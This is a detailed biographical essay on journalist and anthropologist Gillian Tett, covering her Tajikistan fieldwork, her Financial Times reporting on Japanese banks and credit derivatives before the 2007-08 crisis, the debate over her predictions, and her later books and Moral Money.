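# Gillian Tett: anthropologist, Financial Times journalist and Provost of King's College, Cambridge

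## Cambridge, a village in Tajikistan and the Tokyo bureau, 1986 to 2003

Gillian Tett (born 1967) is a British journalist who trained as a social anthropologist. She joined the Financial Times, the London business daily, in 1993 and became known for her articles on the risks building up in credit markets before the financial crisis of 2007-08. She has written four books and still writes a column for the paper. Since October 2023 she has been Provost, the elected head, of King's College, Cambridge.

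### From Clare College to Central Asia

Tett went to Clare College, Cambridge, in 1986 to study anthropology. The fullest account of her early years is her own, in Alan Macfarlane's *Gillian Tett Interview* (2024), a set of three filmed conversations. Macfarlane, an anthropologist, remembered her as a very quiet student. She was looking back more than thirty years, and at least one of the dates she gives is wrong.

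Tett chose anthropology because she wanted to travel. Before university she had worked in and around a hospital in Pakistan and learned Urdu there. As a student she spent two summers in Tibetan regions. On one journey she hitch-hiked alone from Lhasa to Mount Kailash, in western Tibet, and lived among pilgrims there for a couple of months. On another she stayed for three months with a family from Kham, an eastern Tibetan region partly in China's Sichuan province.

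Tett meant to do her doctorate in Kham, but she nearly lost the chance to do one at all. She had spent most of her degree designing theatre sets, and in her first final exam she froze and wrote nothing until the last half hour. She got an upper second, and a research-council grant required a first, but her department found other money. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, fieldwork in Tibet was out of the question, so she chose Tajikistan, a Soviet republic bordering Afghanistan and China. She picked it because Tajik is closely related to Persian and shares vocabulary with Urdu, which gave her a start in the language.

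Anthropologists do fieldwork by living among a group for a long period, watching and taking part, to learn how its members see the world. A survey covers only the questions its designer thought of, but someone who stays for a year can also compare what people do with what they say and notice what they never mention. Tett uses the term "social silence" for what a group leaves undiscussed because it seems obvious, dull or awkward. She takes the idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word *doxa* for beliefs so widely taken for granted that nobody thinks to state or dispute them.

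Bourdieu also saw this as a point about power, since nobody challenges an arrangement that nobody discusses. In an interview with Poynter (2014), the American journalism institute, about her debt to Bourdieu, Tett applied the idea to her own trade, arguing that reporters should examine themselves more than they do. The method's obvious weakness is that most of what a group leaves unsaid is dull, and the concept offers no rule for telling the important silences from the rest. Researchers can use it to decide where to look, but they have to find their evidence elsewhere.

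### Marriage, faith and shame in Obi-Safed

Tett lived for about a year in a village she calls Obi-Safed. The RSA, a London society where she has spoken, dates the research to the early 1990s, the last months of Soviet rule. She studied how people there married, how they thought of themselves, and how they managed to be Muslims in a state that had campaigned against religion for most of seventy years.

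The first published result was Tett's book chapter *Guardians of the Faith?* (1994). It starts from the villagers' own distinction between space where "anyone" could see you and space where only close kin were present. In private they wore their oldest clothes, ate without much ceremony and relaxed the separation of the sexes. Before the Soviet period, women had generally kept out of the more public parts of village life. The villagers thought a woman belonged at the centre of the most traditional and most Islamic side of village life.

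The Soviet ban on public displays of religion affected men more than women, because men had prayed together where officials could see them, while women performed their religious duties at home. An elderly villager told Tett that men who met to pray got into trouble. "The women, though – that was different. No one saw." According to the summary in Zamira Yusufjonova-Abman's *State Feminism in Soviet Central Asia* (2018), Tett found that few men kept the Ramadan fast strictly during the Soviet years, while almost all women did.

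Privacy explains why women could go on practising, but not why they wanted to, or why men gave up the fast, which they could keep almost as discreetly unless workmates saw them skip lunch. Tett then turns to shame, or *sharm* in Tajik. *Contesting Patriarchy in Rural Tajikistan*, a researcher's 2013 blog post, summarises this part of the chapter: village women feared the shame attached to "atheistic" behaviour, and villagers compared them with two stereotypes. The ideal Tajik woman was demure, religious and veiled, while her Russified opposite was unveiled and sexually free. Neighbours saw a woman who let her observance slip as closer to the second stereotype, and her reputation suffered.

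Tett's doctoral thesis of 1996 was titled "Ambiguous Alliances: Marriage and Identity in a Muslim Village in Soviet Tajikistan". In *Great tragedy of anthropology* (2022), an interview with Tett, the sociologist Koray Caliskan describes its argument as one about division of labour. Islam was flexible enough to coexist with an atheist public order, and Muslim family ties, centred on the household, helped people solve economic problems that the official system left them with. On this reading, the villagers' religion made the Soviet economy work better in the village than it would have done alone. It also explains why most households saw no contradiction in being communist in public and Muslim at home, which puzzled outsiders.

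Later writers on Central Asia have mostly built on this work. Yusufjonova-Abman calls it the only Western study of how women helped preserve Islamic practice in rural Soviet Tajikistan. Other Western scholars had written about secret mosques, Sufi brotherhoods and circumcision, which all concerned men. Her own research on the anti-religious campaigns from 1953 to 1982 supports Tett's division between a public Soviet identity and a private Muslim one. Some of her best evidence comes from complaints in government reports that party members paid bride price, took second wives and made their wives and daughters veil, a double life like the one Tett described in Obi-Safed.

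Her material also complicates the old man's remark that no one saw, because the state did pay attention to women but misunderstood them. The campaign that began in 1954 singled them out, reviving women's councils to turn them into atheists and bring them into the cotton fields. But the urban activists who went to the villages rarely asked women why they veiled or prayed, and assumed that husbands and fathers had forced them.

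Yusufjonova-Abman also reports another explanation of women's greater piety, from the Soviet ethnographer Sergei Poliakov. He attributed it to upbringing, since families gave girls more religious teaching than boys, first from mothers and grandmothers and then from a *bibiotun*, a female religious instructor. The two accounts are compatible, and each may be incomplete without the other. Poliakov's explains how religious knowledge was passed down, while Tett's explains why the state failed to stop this and why a grown woman had reason to keep practising. Distinguishing their effects would require a comparison, for instance between women who had a *bibiotun* and neighbours who did not.

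The 2013 blog post comes closest to a direct check, though a light one. Its writer spent a month with a family in Vanj, a district some three hundred miles from the capital, and found that *sharm* still governed how women dressed, married and behaved. The family's men set him to domestic chores after he proved useless at building a house, and in the kitchen he heard women criticise male authority in ways they never did openly. Tett's picture of women as keepers of tradition leaves less room for this kind of dissent, which the private sphere hid from the village just as it had hidden faith from the state. *Empowering Muslim Women* (2012), Noor O'Neill Borbieva's study of neighbouring Kyrgyzstan, cites Tett's chapter beside better-known studies of Muslim women by Lila Abu-Lughod and Saba Mahmood. None of these writers rejects the central finding.

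### How an anthropologist joined the Financial Times

Tett has often said that she left academic anthropology because it was committing "intellectual suicide". She meant that anthropologists had lost confidence in their work. Earlier schools such as functionalism and structuralism had assumed that an anthropologist could say something systematic and useful about a society. By the time she studied the subject, postmodern critics were attacking that assumption, and she felt that anthropologists were putting their energy into proving that nobody had the right to say anything about anybody else. The phrase has been misread to mean that she thought anthropology was a dead end for a career, an interpretation Macfarlane put to her.

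Tett told Macfarlane that she became a reporter "by sheer default". She wrote a couple of freelance pieces during her fieldwork, then asked the FT for a summer internship on its foreign desk. She spent the first week making coffee. In the second week there was a coup in the Soviet Union, and since nobody else in the building spoke Russian, she phoned her contacts and turned her doctoral material into an article on nationalism. Days later the foreign editor shouted across the newsroom to ask who would go to Lithuania, and he gave her $1,000. She flew via Berlin and landed in Vilnius without a visa. She asked the border officials for a Lithuanian one, and they wrote something out on a piece of paper. She came back about eight months later, having worked as a war reporter.

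The internship was much more likely in the summer of 1991 than in the summer of 1990, the date Tett gives. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev took place in August 1991, and nothing similar happened in August 1990. The later year also fits the eight months of reporting, few months at Cambridge and application to the paper's graduate scheme that came before she started there in 1993. However, she remembers taking a taxi from West to East Berlin as if between two separate cities, which fits 1990 better because Germany reunited in October of that year.

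Accounts of her doctorate also conflict. In 2009 she told the trade paper Press Gazette, in Owen Amos's *Journalist of the year Gillian Tett*, that she completed the PhD and then joined the FT. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, gives the same order in its biography of her, and she repeated it to Caliskan. But she told Macfarlane that she put the thesis aside when she joined the paper, for what turned out to be two years, and this version fits the thesis's date of 1996. She therefore finished the thesis while already working as a reporter, and left anthropology more gradually than the usual story suggests.

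In 1993, a recession year, the FT took Tett as its only trainee and sent her to a journalism school in the south of England. By her account, she confronted the course supervisor over his sexual harassment of other trainees, the school expelled her, and the paper hired her anyway. Colleagues thought her anthropology irrelevant. She wanted to cover wars and, she told Amos, regarded a stint on the foreign exchange team as a penance. She changed her mind when she found that she could learn financial jargon as she had learned Tajik, and that politics and even wars made little sense without knowing where the money went.

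Tett also had to unlearn some habits. An anthropologist might spend a year studying Tajikistan, but a reporter gets a week or two at best and often has to write within the day. Her rule of thumb was that it is better to have 70 per cent of the truth than to hold out for all of it, since rivals will mostly manage 30. Editors accepted pieces that relied on cultural stereotypes, and she counted the temptation to write them among the worst compromises of the job. Reporters also ask pointed questions to save time, so they tend to hear about what they already had in mind. Tett tried to keep the open-ended listening she had learned as an anthropologist, and in Tokyo she had time for it.

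### Tokyo and the Long-Term Credit Bank

The paper sent her to Japan in 1997 for five years, as deputy bureau chief and later bureau chief. When she arrived, bad loans from the property and share bubble of the 1980s were pushing the country's banks into crisis. Until then, she says, Japanese reporters had covered the banks from the inside while foreigners had stayed outside, but that was just beginning to change. She used the approach she had used in the village, spending many hours with bankers and letting them talk. On a Japanese friend's advice she put "Dr Tett" on her business cards, which hid her sex, and she found that this spared her some of the condescension a young woman could expect.

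Her main case was the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, one of a handful of institutions set up after the war to supply industry with long-term loans. In the late 1990s it tried and failed to save itself through a short-lived alliance with a Swiss bank. The government nationalised it in October 1998 and later committed more than ¥3 trillion of public money to cover its losses. In March 2000 the state sold it to investors led by the American private equity firm Ripplewood, who paid about ¥1 billion for the bank and put in ¥120 billion of new capital, about $1.1 billion in all. That June it took the name Shinsei, or "new birth".

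*Saving the Sun*, Tett's first book (2003), tells this story through three men. Katsunobu Onogi ran the old bank as it headed for collapse. Timothy Collins led the American buyers. Masamoto Yashiro, a Japanese executive who had lived for years in the United States, took charge of Shinsei and had to help the two sides understand each other. Tett got to know the Japanese bankers soon after she arrived and the Americans after the purchase, so she could report the same events from both sides. She took about a year's leave to write the book in the style of a novel, and called it the hardest she has written.

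In her analysis, the two sides had different ideas of what a loan is. An American bank sets its interest rate according to risk. If one borrower in a hundred fails and repays nothing, the lender must charge all hundred about 1 percentage point above its own costs to break even. If one in twenty fails, it must charge a little over 5 points. On this view almost any borrower is acceptable at some rate, and the banker's skill lies in finding it. Tett found in 1997 that Japanese banks traditionally did not adjust their rates to risk in this way. They lent at low rates or not at all, and anyone they turned down had to go to consumer-finance companies outside the banking system. A good banker chose clients well and stood by them, because money expressed a relationship and helped to create one.

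Each system can fail in a different way. A bank that does not grade its loans by risk gets no early signal when a client weakens, because the interest rate never changes, and it must choose between continuing to lend and cutting the client off. When many clients are weak at once, continuing to lend is kinder but lets the losses grow unseen. Pricing loans by risk avoids this only if the bank can measure the risk, which was an important condition in Tett's later work on credit derivatives.

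The difference led to a crisis in 2000, when Sogo, a department-store group whose collapse has its own chapter in the book, asked its lenders to forgive part of its debts. By custom they would have agreed. Shinsei refused and handed its loans back to the state, and within weeks Sogo had filed for bankruptcy protection. The clash was partly cultural, but the sale contract also gave Shinsei the right to return any inherited loan whose value fell by a fifth or more within three years. Shinsei therefore had little reason to support a weak customer, whatever its managers believed about relationships.

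A cultural explanation is weakest when incentives could explain the same behaviour, and Tett's larger contrasts are open to the same doubt. She likes to repeat what the head of a big Japanese bank told her about cutting a wage bill by 20 per cent. In Japan everyone, including the chief executive, takes a 20 per cent pay cut; in England the company fires 20 per cent of its staff; in America it fires 40 per cent and doubles the chief executive's pay. The joke reflects a real difference, but it comes close to the stereotyping she names as a vice of her trade. The consumer-finance companies also complicate the contrast, because they charged risky borrowers high rates. Only Japan's banks were unused to pricing by risk, and regulation and their long dependence on the finance ministry may explain that just as well as culture does.

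Her account of what people suffered is less open to argument. Some of the old bank's managers killed themselves, and the police arrested others, including Onogi. Japan's Supreme Court acquitted him and two colleagues in 2008. Yashiro took over a traumatised workforce, and Tett says the bank's American owners had little feeling for what the staff had been through. He rebuilt the bank, and his strategy worked well for several years. Then the other Japanese banks copied it and, in her judgement, did it better, which suggests that their way of lending was much easier to change than talk of a culture clash implies.

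## Warnings about credit markets and "Fool's Gold", 2003 to 2009

### Lex and the iceberg memo

After *Saving the Sun*, Tett planned to go to Iran as a foreign correspondent, but stayed in London and joined Lex, the FT's daily column of short, unsigned comments on companies and markets. She told Macfarlane that she took the job only because nothing else was on offer. She soon became deputy head, which meant little in a team of six. The head resigned on her second day back from leave, and she ran the column for most of a year.

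While on Lex she wrote a memo criticising the FT's coverage of finance, and in it she compared finance to an iceberg. Newspapers wrote a great deal about shares and currencies, the part above the water, but ignored debt, credit and derivatives, which earned the City of London most of its revenue. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a loan.) She failed to get several other jobs, including economics editor; she had no economics degree. In 2005, on the strength of the memo, the paper made her capital markets editor. She thought her career was over. Her team of three or four worked in the basement next to the rubbish bins, while the economics writers had offices overlooking the river.

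Tett attributes the memo to her training, especially Bourdieu's idea of social silence. The Australian journalist Peter Martin (2009), in a blog post titled *Fool's Gold*, gave a simpler account, in which she asked where the money was going and whether the paper's reporters were looking there. Any editor with a breakdown of bank revenues could have asked the same thing, but hardly any did, and this is the best evidence for her explanation.

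### The conference in Nice

Tett told her new colleagues to get out of the office and talk to bankers, and in spring 2005 she went to a derivatives conference in Nice. She could barely follow the discussion, but the event reminded her of the weddings she had studied in Tajikistan. A scattered group had come together to renew its ties and to confirm a shared view of the world through speeches and small talk. The traders worked in cities as far apart as New York and Singapore, yet felt closer to each other than to colleagues in their own banks, who did not understand what they did. They also discussed money in mathematical terms without mentioning the people who borrowed it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie picked out this last observation in his review of her book in the London Review of Books (2009).

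The traders believed in liquidity, the ease with which people can buy and sell an asset. They thought that if every loan could trade freely, trading would set the right price for every risk and the system would become safer. Tett saw two contradictions in this. The traders said their inventions reduced risk, but products too complex for anyone to understand created a new risk. They also praised mark-to-market accounting, which values an asset at its current market price, yet many of their products hardly traded, so banks valued them with models.

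Some of this is hindsight. Tett told Macfarlane that "subsequently" one could look back and see the contradictions. In an FT Magazine article from the following spring, *The dream machine* (2006), she called the conference a ritual and the business a "strange land", but did not mention weddings or the difficulty of valuing the products. She was already treating bankers as a foreign people, but she probably developed the full comparison later.

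### How Bistro worked

Almost all the speakers in Nice had once worked at the American bank J.P. Morgan, and Tett spent the next months tracking down members of its old derivatives team. A credit derivative lets one party pass the risk of a borrower's default to another without selling the loan. In one of the team's first credit derivatives, in the mid-1990s, an investor collected a fee and promised to compensate the bank if any of three European government bonds defaulted. Other banks were trying similar contracts, and J.P. Morgan's contribution was to apply the idea to hundreds of loans at once.

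The bank did this in December 1997 with a deal it named Bistro, which covered $9.7 billion of loans to 307 companies. Regulators required a bank to hold capital worth 8 per cent of such loans, about $776 million in this case, however safe the borrowers were. J.P. Morgan wanted to keep the loans but shed the risk, and to free some of that capital for new lending. It passed the default risk to a company created for the deal, which sold $700 million of securities to investors.

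Bistro was an early CDO (collateralised debt obligation), a security built from a pool of debts and sold in layers called tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. Once defaults had used up a small reserve, investors in the junior tranche lost money first, and in exchange they earned the highest returns. Investors in the senior tranche lost money only after the junior tranche was wiped out. The returns below are in percentage points above Libor, the rate at which big banks lent to each other.

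| Tranche | Size | Who took the risk | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-senior (last to lose) | About $9 billion | J.P. Morgan, then AIG | 0.02% of the sum insured |
| Senior | $700 million, together with the junior | Investors | Libor plus 0.60 points |
| Junior (first to lose) | $700 million, together with the senior | Investors | Libor plus 3.75 points |

J.P. Morgan had raised only $700 million because it thought larger losses almost impossible. The rating agency Moody's expected two or three of the 307 companies (0.82 per cent) to default each year, and the investors' money would have run out only after about thirty defaults. Regulators still wanted someone to cover the remaining $9 billion. The American insurer AIG agreed to do so for 0.02 per cent a year, or $1.8 million. Bank capital rules did not apply to AIG, so it was free to set aside almost nothing against the risk.

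US regulators then decided that banks could keep the super-senior tranche and hold a fifth of the usual capital against it. For every $10 billion of corporate loans, the requirement could fall from $800 million to $160 million. For a while J.P. Morgan stopped passing on its super-senior risk. Then Bill Demchak, one of the team's leaders, grew uneasy about how much of this risk was building up on the bank's books and told his team to reduce it again, although by 1999 the insurance cost about 0.11 per cent a year.

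### Why mortgages broke the design

The safety of the upper tranches depended on correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Suppose a bank pools 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, about five loans fail, and the chance of more than twenty failing is almost zero. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, there is a 95 per cent chance that no loans fail and a 5 per cent chance that they all do. The average loss is the same, but with perfect correlation the super-senior tranche is as risky as any single loan.

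For companies, analysts often assumed a correlation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they had long records of defaults and share prices to support it. They had no comparable records for mortgages. In 1999 the German bank Bayerische Landesbank asked J.P. Morgan for a Bistro-style deal on $14 billion of debt, mostly American mortgages. US house prices had not fallen nationally since the 1930s, so nobody could tell how many homeowners would default together in a slump. Krishna Varikooty, one of the team's mathematicians, said they could not estimate the risk precisely without this figure. The team raised a larger cushion of investors' money than usual and went ahead. It did one more large mortgage deal and then mostly stopped doing them.

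Other banks carried on, pooling mortgage-backed securities, which are themselves tranches of pools of home loans, and selling the result as CDOs. Standard & Poor's, another rating agency, again used 0.3 as its starting assumption. A specialist told MacKenzie that a figure of 0.5 might have made many of these deals uneconomic. At the time 0.3 looked cautious, because the agency's own statistics pointed to a lower figure.

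The statistics could not show that banks were producing nearly identical securities. A former auditor told MacKenzie that he had once mistakenly checked the summary tables for one security against the loan data for another, and they almost matched. Each security contained mortgages from all over the country, which protected it against a local slump but meant a national slump would hit every security at once.

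The losses were concentrated in the super-senior tranches. By 2005 these paid as little as 0.15 percentage points over Libor, too little for most outside investors, so banks kept their own and bought other banks'. A bank that could borrow at Libor seemed to be earning free money, but the margin was so small that a trader needed an enormous holding to earn a large bonus. AIG insured $560 billion of these tranches, and by June 2009 the US government's rescue of the company had reached $173 billion.

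### What she published before August 2007

Tett says she became convinced in late 2005 that a crisis was coming, then went on leave and expected to miss it. When she returned in 2006, the markets had become even more extreme, and for about two months she thought she had been wrong. She then changed her mind again and began a series of warnings.

*The dream machine*, which Tett published in March 2006, was much milder than what she remembers believing. Most of it is a lively history of the J.P. Morgan team and its weekend in Florida, where the bankers threw each other into a swimming pool. Tett put the credit-derivatives market at $12 trillion, about the size of the American economy, and called Bistro "almost too good to be true". Near the end she warned that nobody was sure where the loan risk had gone, or how investors and hedge funds would cope with heavy losses. She also gave the bankers'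 answer that, if ten large companies collapsed, the damage would be spread in millions of tiny pieces.

In that article, Tett wrote that banks had sold the risk of default to somebody else, but she overlooked the super-senior tranche. Bistro's investors had taken on only about 7 per cent of the total exposure. The rest, the super-senior tranche, had stayed with the bank or gone to an insurer, and this part of the design later caused most of the damage. The disaster she imagined was a string of company failures. She did not mention AIG, the rating agencies or subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records.

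By the end of the year she had turned to the rating agencies, in "Financial wizards' debt to ratings agencies" (November 2006), and she returned to them in "Failing grades?" (May 2007). This was much closer to the real weakness, because high ratings made mortgage CDOs easy to sell. "Elaborate debt deals spread risk but distort the data" (January 2007) states her position in its title: the deals did spread risk, as bankers said, but they also made the figures harder to trust.

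Her bluntest warning came in a column that same month, which quoted an email from an anonymous banker. The journalist Paul Lashmar (2008) reproduces part of it in *Sub-prime*, a study of the British press before the crisis. The banker wrote that such financially weak institutions had never before owned so much of the riskiest debt. The banker added that CDOs often carried nine times leverage, with borrowed money magnifying both gains and losses. Less than €20,000 of investors' own capital stood behind each €1 million of CDO bonds, so a 2 per cent fall in price would wipe it out. Ninefold leverage alone would leave at least €100,000, so the investors must have been borrowing as well. The banker was right about leverage but expected the trouble among weak institutions, whereas many of the worst losses were at banks that had looked strong, such as Citigroup and UBS.

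On 9 August 2007 banks sharply cut their lending to each other, and the crisis began. That month the finance blogger Felix Salmon (2007) called Tett the best-informed journalist on derivatives in the mainstream financial press. He also thought her prone to pessimism but accepted that warning of weaknesses was part of her job. His assessment is useful evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew how bad the crisis would get.

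### The claim that she predicted the crisis

Accounts of Tett's prediction of the credit crunch give at least three different dates. The speakers' agency Leigh Bureau, on its page *Gillian Tett*, says she predicted it "three years ahead of anyone else", but later on the same page dates her warnings to 2007. MoneyWeek's biography of her, printed with Somerset Webb's interview *Gillian Tett on the real cause of the crash*, gives 2006, and The Daily Beast's *JP Morgan's Tribal Warriors* gives 2005.

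Tett says she was concerned about credit markets in 2005, and she published her strongest warnings in 2007. Three years before August 2007, she had not yet started on the capital markets desk. The claim that she gave warnings "ahead of anyone else" is wrong whichever date is used. Lashmar notes that people in the City and at Britain's financial regulator were calling CDOs "toxic" as early as 2002, and that the investor Warren Buffett had described derivatives as financial weapons of mass destruction. In Nice, a banker sitting next to Tett complained that journalists kept writing that derivatives would blow up the world.

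Tett herself claims less, telling Macfarlane that she "absolutely did not predict the scale of the crisis or the consequences", only that something was going badly wrong. Her later articles support this. ICIS, a chemical-industry news service whose blogger followed her closely, summarised three scenarios she set out in December 2007. The worst was an American recession in which banks cut lending and highly indebted companies failed, with no mention in the summary of banks themselves collapsing. By March 2008 she was asking whether some of Iceland's banks, which failed that October, had become "too big to rescue".

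In October 2023 Macfarlane told Tett that her Wikipedia entry credited her with predicting the crisis but then questioned whether anyone could find the articles. She replied that people who disliked her had vandalised the page several times, and that after she consulted colleagues at the FT, they had added references. FT staff were not neutral editors, but the articles exist and anyone can check their dates. They show that she was warning about complex credit before August 2007, but not that she forecast a global banking crisis in 2005.

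Tett still did better than most other journalists. Lashmar searched a newspaper database and found no serious warning about CDOs from any British journalist before 2007, though he stressed that the search was preliminary and asked for counter-examples. *The dream machine* is a partial counter-example, but it also fits his remark that articles raising concerns had an air of business as usual. In Press Gazette's *Sub-prime a crisis in journalism* (2008), he called Tett's January column "a small hint of what was to come". He was more impressed by the economist Ann Pettifor, who warned in the Guardian in August 2006 that a fall in American house prices could cause a global recession. The crisis came from the combination of the housing risks Pettifor had seen and the credit risks Tett had seen.

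American reporters defended their record more firmly. Dean Starkman's *Power Problem* (Type Investigations, 2009) opens with several who insisted they had given ample warning. Starkman tested this claim by reading the coverage systematically. *Dean Starkman and The Watchdog that Didn't Bark* (Corporate Crime Reporter) quotes his later conclusion that the mainstream business press had failed to meet "even minimum standards of investigative reporting" on financial institutions. *The dream machine* would not have met his standard either, since Tett explained a market in it without investigating any bank's holdings.

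Researchers disagree about why the press missed so much. One reporter told Lashmar that only a handful of people knew what was in a CDO, so the story needed a whistleblower. The media scholar Aeron Davis argued that financial journalists depend too heavily on the goodwill of City sources. Tett blamed social silence, meaning that outsiders thought credit too dull and technical to bother with. Her own career lends some support to all three explanations. Her strongest column came from a banker's email, bankers attacked her for her articles, and news editors often found her ideas "weird and boring". She says the FT never pressed her to stop, perhaps because so few people there noticed what her team was doing.

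### "Fool's Gold" and the argument over causes

Tett had the idea for a book on credit derivatives early in 2007, according to her paperback preface, quoted in Business Traveller's *Business book review Fool's Gold*. *Fool's Gold*, published in 2009, follows the J.P. Morgan team from the first deals to the crash and argues that a useful invention did harm when other banks applied it without the team's caution. A listener at a talk she gave in Brussels reported in From the Heart of Europe's *Gillian Tett on the causes of the financial crisis* that she presented the book as a study of a small tribe with a blind faith in globalisation, innovation and the market.

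MacKenzie called "Fool's Gold" by far the most insightful of the first books on the crisis. He had interviewed many of the same people and considered whether Tett had "gone native", the anthropologist's term for adopting the outlook of the group one studies. He thought she had not, because J.P. Morgan really had declined to mass-produce mortgage CDOs and its solvency was never in doubt.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Tragedy of Getting What You Want*, also recommended the book but found it too kind to its sources. In his retelling, arrogant and inexperienced young bankers weakened a basic function of banking, checking borrowers, because a bank that passes on the risk of a loan has little reason to do so. They then lobbied to keep their market unregulated. Shalizi's objection is strong because he takes his facts from the book itself. Tett describes the lobbying too, but treats the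 corruption as something that came later and from outside.

Her explanation of the crisis became simpler over time. In *Silos and silences* (2010), a paper for the Banque de France, she accepted that others blamed bad regulation, deliberate concealment and regulators who had grown too close to the banks. To these causes she wanted to add social silence and silos, departments so closed off that their members do not see how their work affects the rest. By 2015, when she was promoting *The Silo Effect*, MoneyWeek summarised her view as being that the crisis had "nothing to do with greed" and came from tunnel vision. This is odd given that the British and American subtitles of *Fool's Gold* both blame greed. She told Macfarlane that bankers were often greedy, but so are people in general. If greed is constant, it cannot explain why the crisis came when it did.

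The evidence for silos is good. MacKenzie found that most investment banks handled mortgage securities and corporate CDOs in separate departments that had little to do with each other. At some insurers, one department cheaply insured CDOs full of mortgage risks that the firm's own mortgage experts would have charged heavily for or refused. Tett told Somerset Webb that managers at UBS worried about hedge funds and corporate buyouts but missed the subprime CDOs their own bank held.

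But even if greed is constant, the rewards for acting on it can change. Traders earned bonuses on super-senior holdings whose losses might come years later. In *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (2009), the economists Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin put part of the blame on ratings that were higher than the securities deserved. Fraud also mattered. The Miami Herald found that 5,306 people with criminal records had become mortgage sellers in Florida during the boom, though specialists told MacKenzie that fraud had always existed and that only its scale had grown. Shalizi thought the new instruments hardly mattered, because banks had borrowed thirty dollars or more for each dollar of their own and much of the system existed to escape regulation.

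J.P. Morgan is the best test of Tett's theory. Its team understood the correlation problem and stayed out of the mortgage business, so knowledge helped. But caution cost the bank profits during the boom, and Shalizi concluded from Tett's own account that shareholders would probably have forced it to join in if the bubble had lasted a little longer. Silos explain why so many bankers missed the danger, but they explain much less well why those who saw it came under pressure to ignore it.

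Tett won the Wincott prize for financial journalism in 2007 for her capital markets coverage and was named British Business Journalist of the Year in 2008. In 2009 the British Press Awards named her Journalist of the Year, and *Fool's Gold* won Financial Book of the Year at the Spear's Book Awards. She told Macfarlane that the honours were "in some ways undeserved". She thought that senior journalists felt guilty about having missed the crisis, and that she was the one person they could point to.

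## New York, Moral Money and the case for anthropology, 2010 to 2023

### Running the American newsroom

On 1 March 2010 the FT named Tett its US managing editor, in charge of the print and online editions in the Americas. The Financial Times (2010) announced that she would start at once but would not move to New York full time until September. She told Macfarlane that the promotion came as a shock, and she considers it her real entry into management.

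Tett was US managing editor twice, and biographies disagree about when. She left on 1 September 2012 to write a book, and Martin Dickson, the paper's deputy editor, replaced her. According to Press Gazette's *FT deputy becomes new US managing editor*, she was to return early in 2013 as an assistant editor, in a "top management and comment role". The FT did not announce her reappointment as US managing editor until 15 May 2014, the date of Ponsford's report (2014), *Gillian Tett put in charge of FT's US editorial operation*. According to the editor's memo to staff, which Roush published in *Dickson, US managing editor, retiring from Financial Times*, she would formally take over on 1 September 2014. She was out of the job for two years, though she remembers "a year gap in 2012". The Milken Institute dates her second term from 2013, probably because of her planned return that year.

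Her second term ended on 15 April 2019, when Peter Spiegel, the FT's news editor, succeeded her. She had run the newsroom for about seven years in all. As Roush (2019) reported in *FT names Spiegel its new U.S. managing editor*, she stayed in New York as editor-at-large and chair of a new US editorial board, and kept writing two columns a week.

By her own count, Tett never managed more than about 60 people at the FT. In *Q&A with the FT's Martin Dickson* (2013), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, Dickson put the North American staff at about 50 journalists and described the job as managing them, developing their careers and being the paper's public face at events and on television. Tett liked building teams and encouraging younger reporters but found much of the bureaucracy maddening.

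She told Macfarlane that keeping good people became harder as American salaries rose further above British ones, especially after Brexit. Meanwhile the newsroom was moving from a daily print deadline to publishing around the clock. It had to produce video and audio as well as text, and rivals were spending heavily on data analysis and graphics. Readers could now choose their own mix of news and argue with the author.

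Donald Trump's election in 2016 upset the routine further. The White House had mostly released news at staged press conferences, but now much of it arrived by tweet, and reporters were often unsure whom to contact. Tett's account of these years is mainly about speed and logistics, with much less anthropology than her stories about Tokyo or the derivatives traders. The anthropology appears mainly in her description of the FT in America as an "insider outsider", influential among the country's elites but run from London, a position similar to the one anthropologists try to get into. But the elites she names were financial, political and coastal, and much of Trump's support came from elsewhere.

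### "The Silo Effect" and Sony

The book Tett took leave to write was probably *The Silo Effect*, which came out in 2015. It grew out of her view that bankers had failed to see past their own departments, and extends that argument to other organisations. One of its main examples is Sony, which launched the Walkman portable cassette player in 1979.

By the end of the 1990s Sony seemed to have everything it needed to make a digital successor. As Tett told Macfarlane, the company had hardware, software, music, consumer products and design. But it had divided them into rigid departments that could not work together. A digital music player needs a device, a program to load it and a supply of songs, all of which have to fit together. When each department looks after only one part, they can all do good work while nobody is responsible for the whole. Apple, which had no record company, brought out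 the iPod in 2001 and came to dominate the market.

The Sony example has the same weakness as her account of the banks, because it is hard to tell whether people failed to see a problem or did not want to see it. Sony's music business sold recordings, and digital files are easy to copy, so it had reason to be wary of a player that made copying more attractive. Better communication would not have removed that conflict. Apple had no record sales to protect, which may have helped it as much as its more unified organisation did.

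Macfarlane objected that silos are necessary, and Tett agreed completely. She said that people have so much information that they cannot act without sorting it into categories, as they sort a sock drawer. A separate team can also move quickly, develop new ideas and be held to account for its results. Silos become dangerous when their boundaries stay fixed while the world around them changes. Macfarlane offered an industrialist friend's phrase, "bounded but leaky", which Tett called brilliant.

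Tett's own capital markets team fits this description. It was so isolated that she and the head of a neighbouring team reorganised both groups without anyone noticing, and that she could cover credit as she liked. Once a day she went to persuade the news editors to take her stories.

Her concession makes the theory more believable but less useful as a guide. If silos help in stable conditions and do harm when conditions change, a manager has to know whether conditions are changing, which is usually clear only afterwards.

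### How Moral Money began

Tett's next project began with unwanted emails about ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria used in business and investment. Public relations firms sent her many of them after the 2016 election, when she wanted to concentrate on Trump. She thought companies were laundering their reputations and joked that the letters stood for "eye-roll, sneer and groan". In an interview with the Brunswick Review (2024), published by a corporate advisory firm, she said she eventually asked herself why she was getting so many of these emails.

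She then went to ESG conferences and listened, as she had in Nice. She came away thinking that companies were moving from "tunnel vision", which took in only profits and shareholders, to "lateral vision", which also took in employees, the environment and society. Her colleagues at first reacted mostly negatively. Nikkei, the FT's Japanese owner, paid for a trial.

The result was Moral Money, a newsletter and online platform that the FT launched in June 2019. Talking Biz News (2019), a site about business journalism, listed Moral Money's subjects as ESG, corporate purpose and impact investing, which seeks a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. The FT also had a commercial motive, since it wanted a larger audience in the United States.

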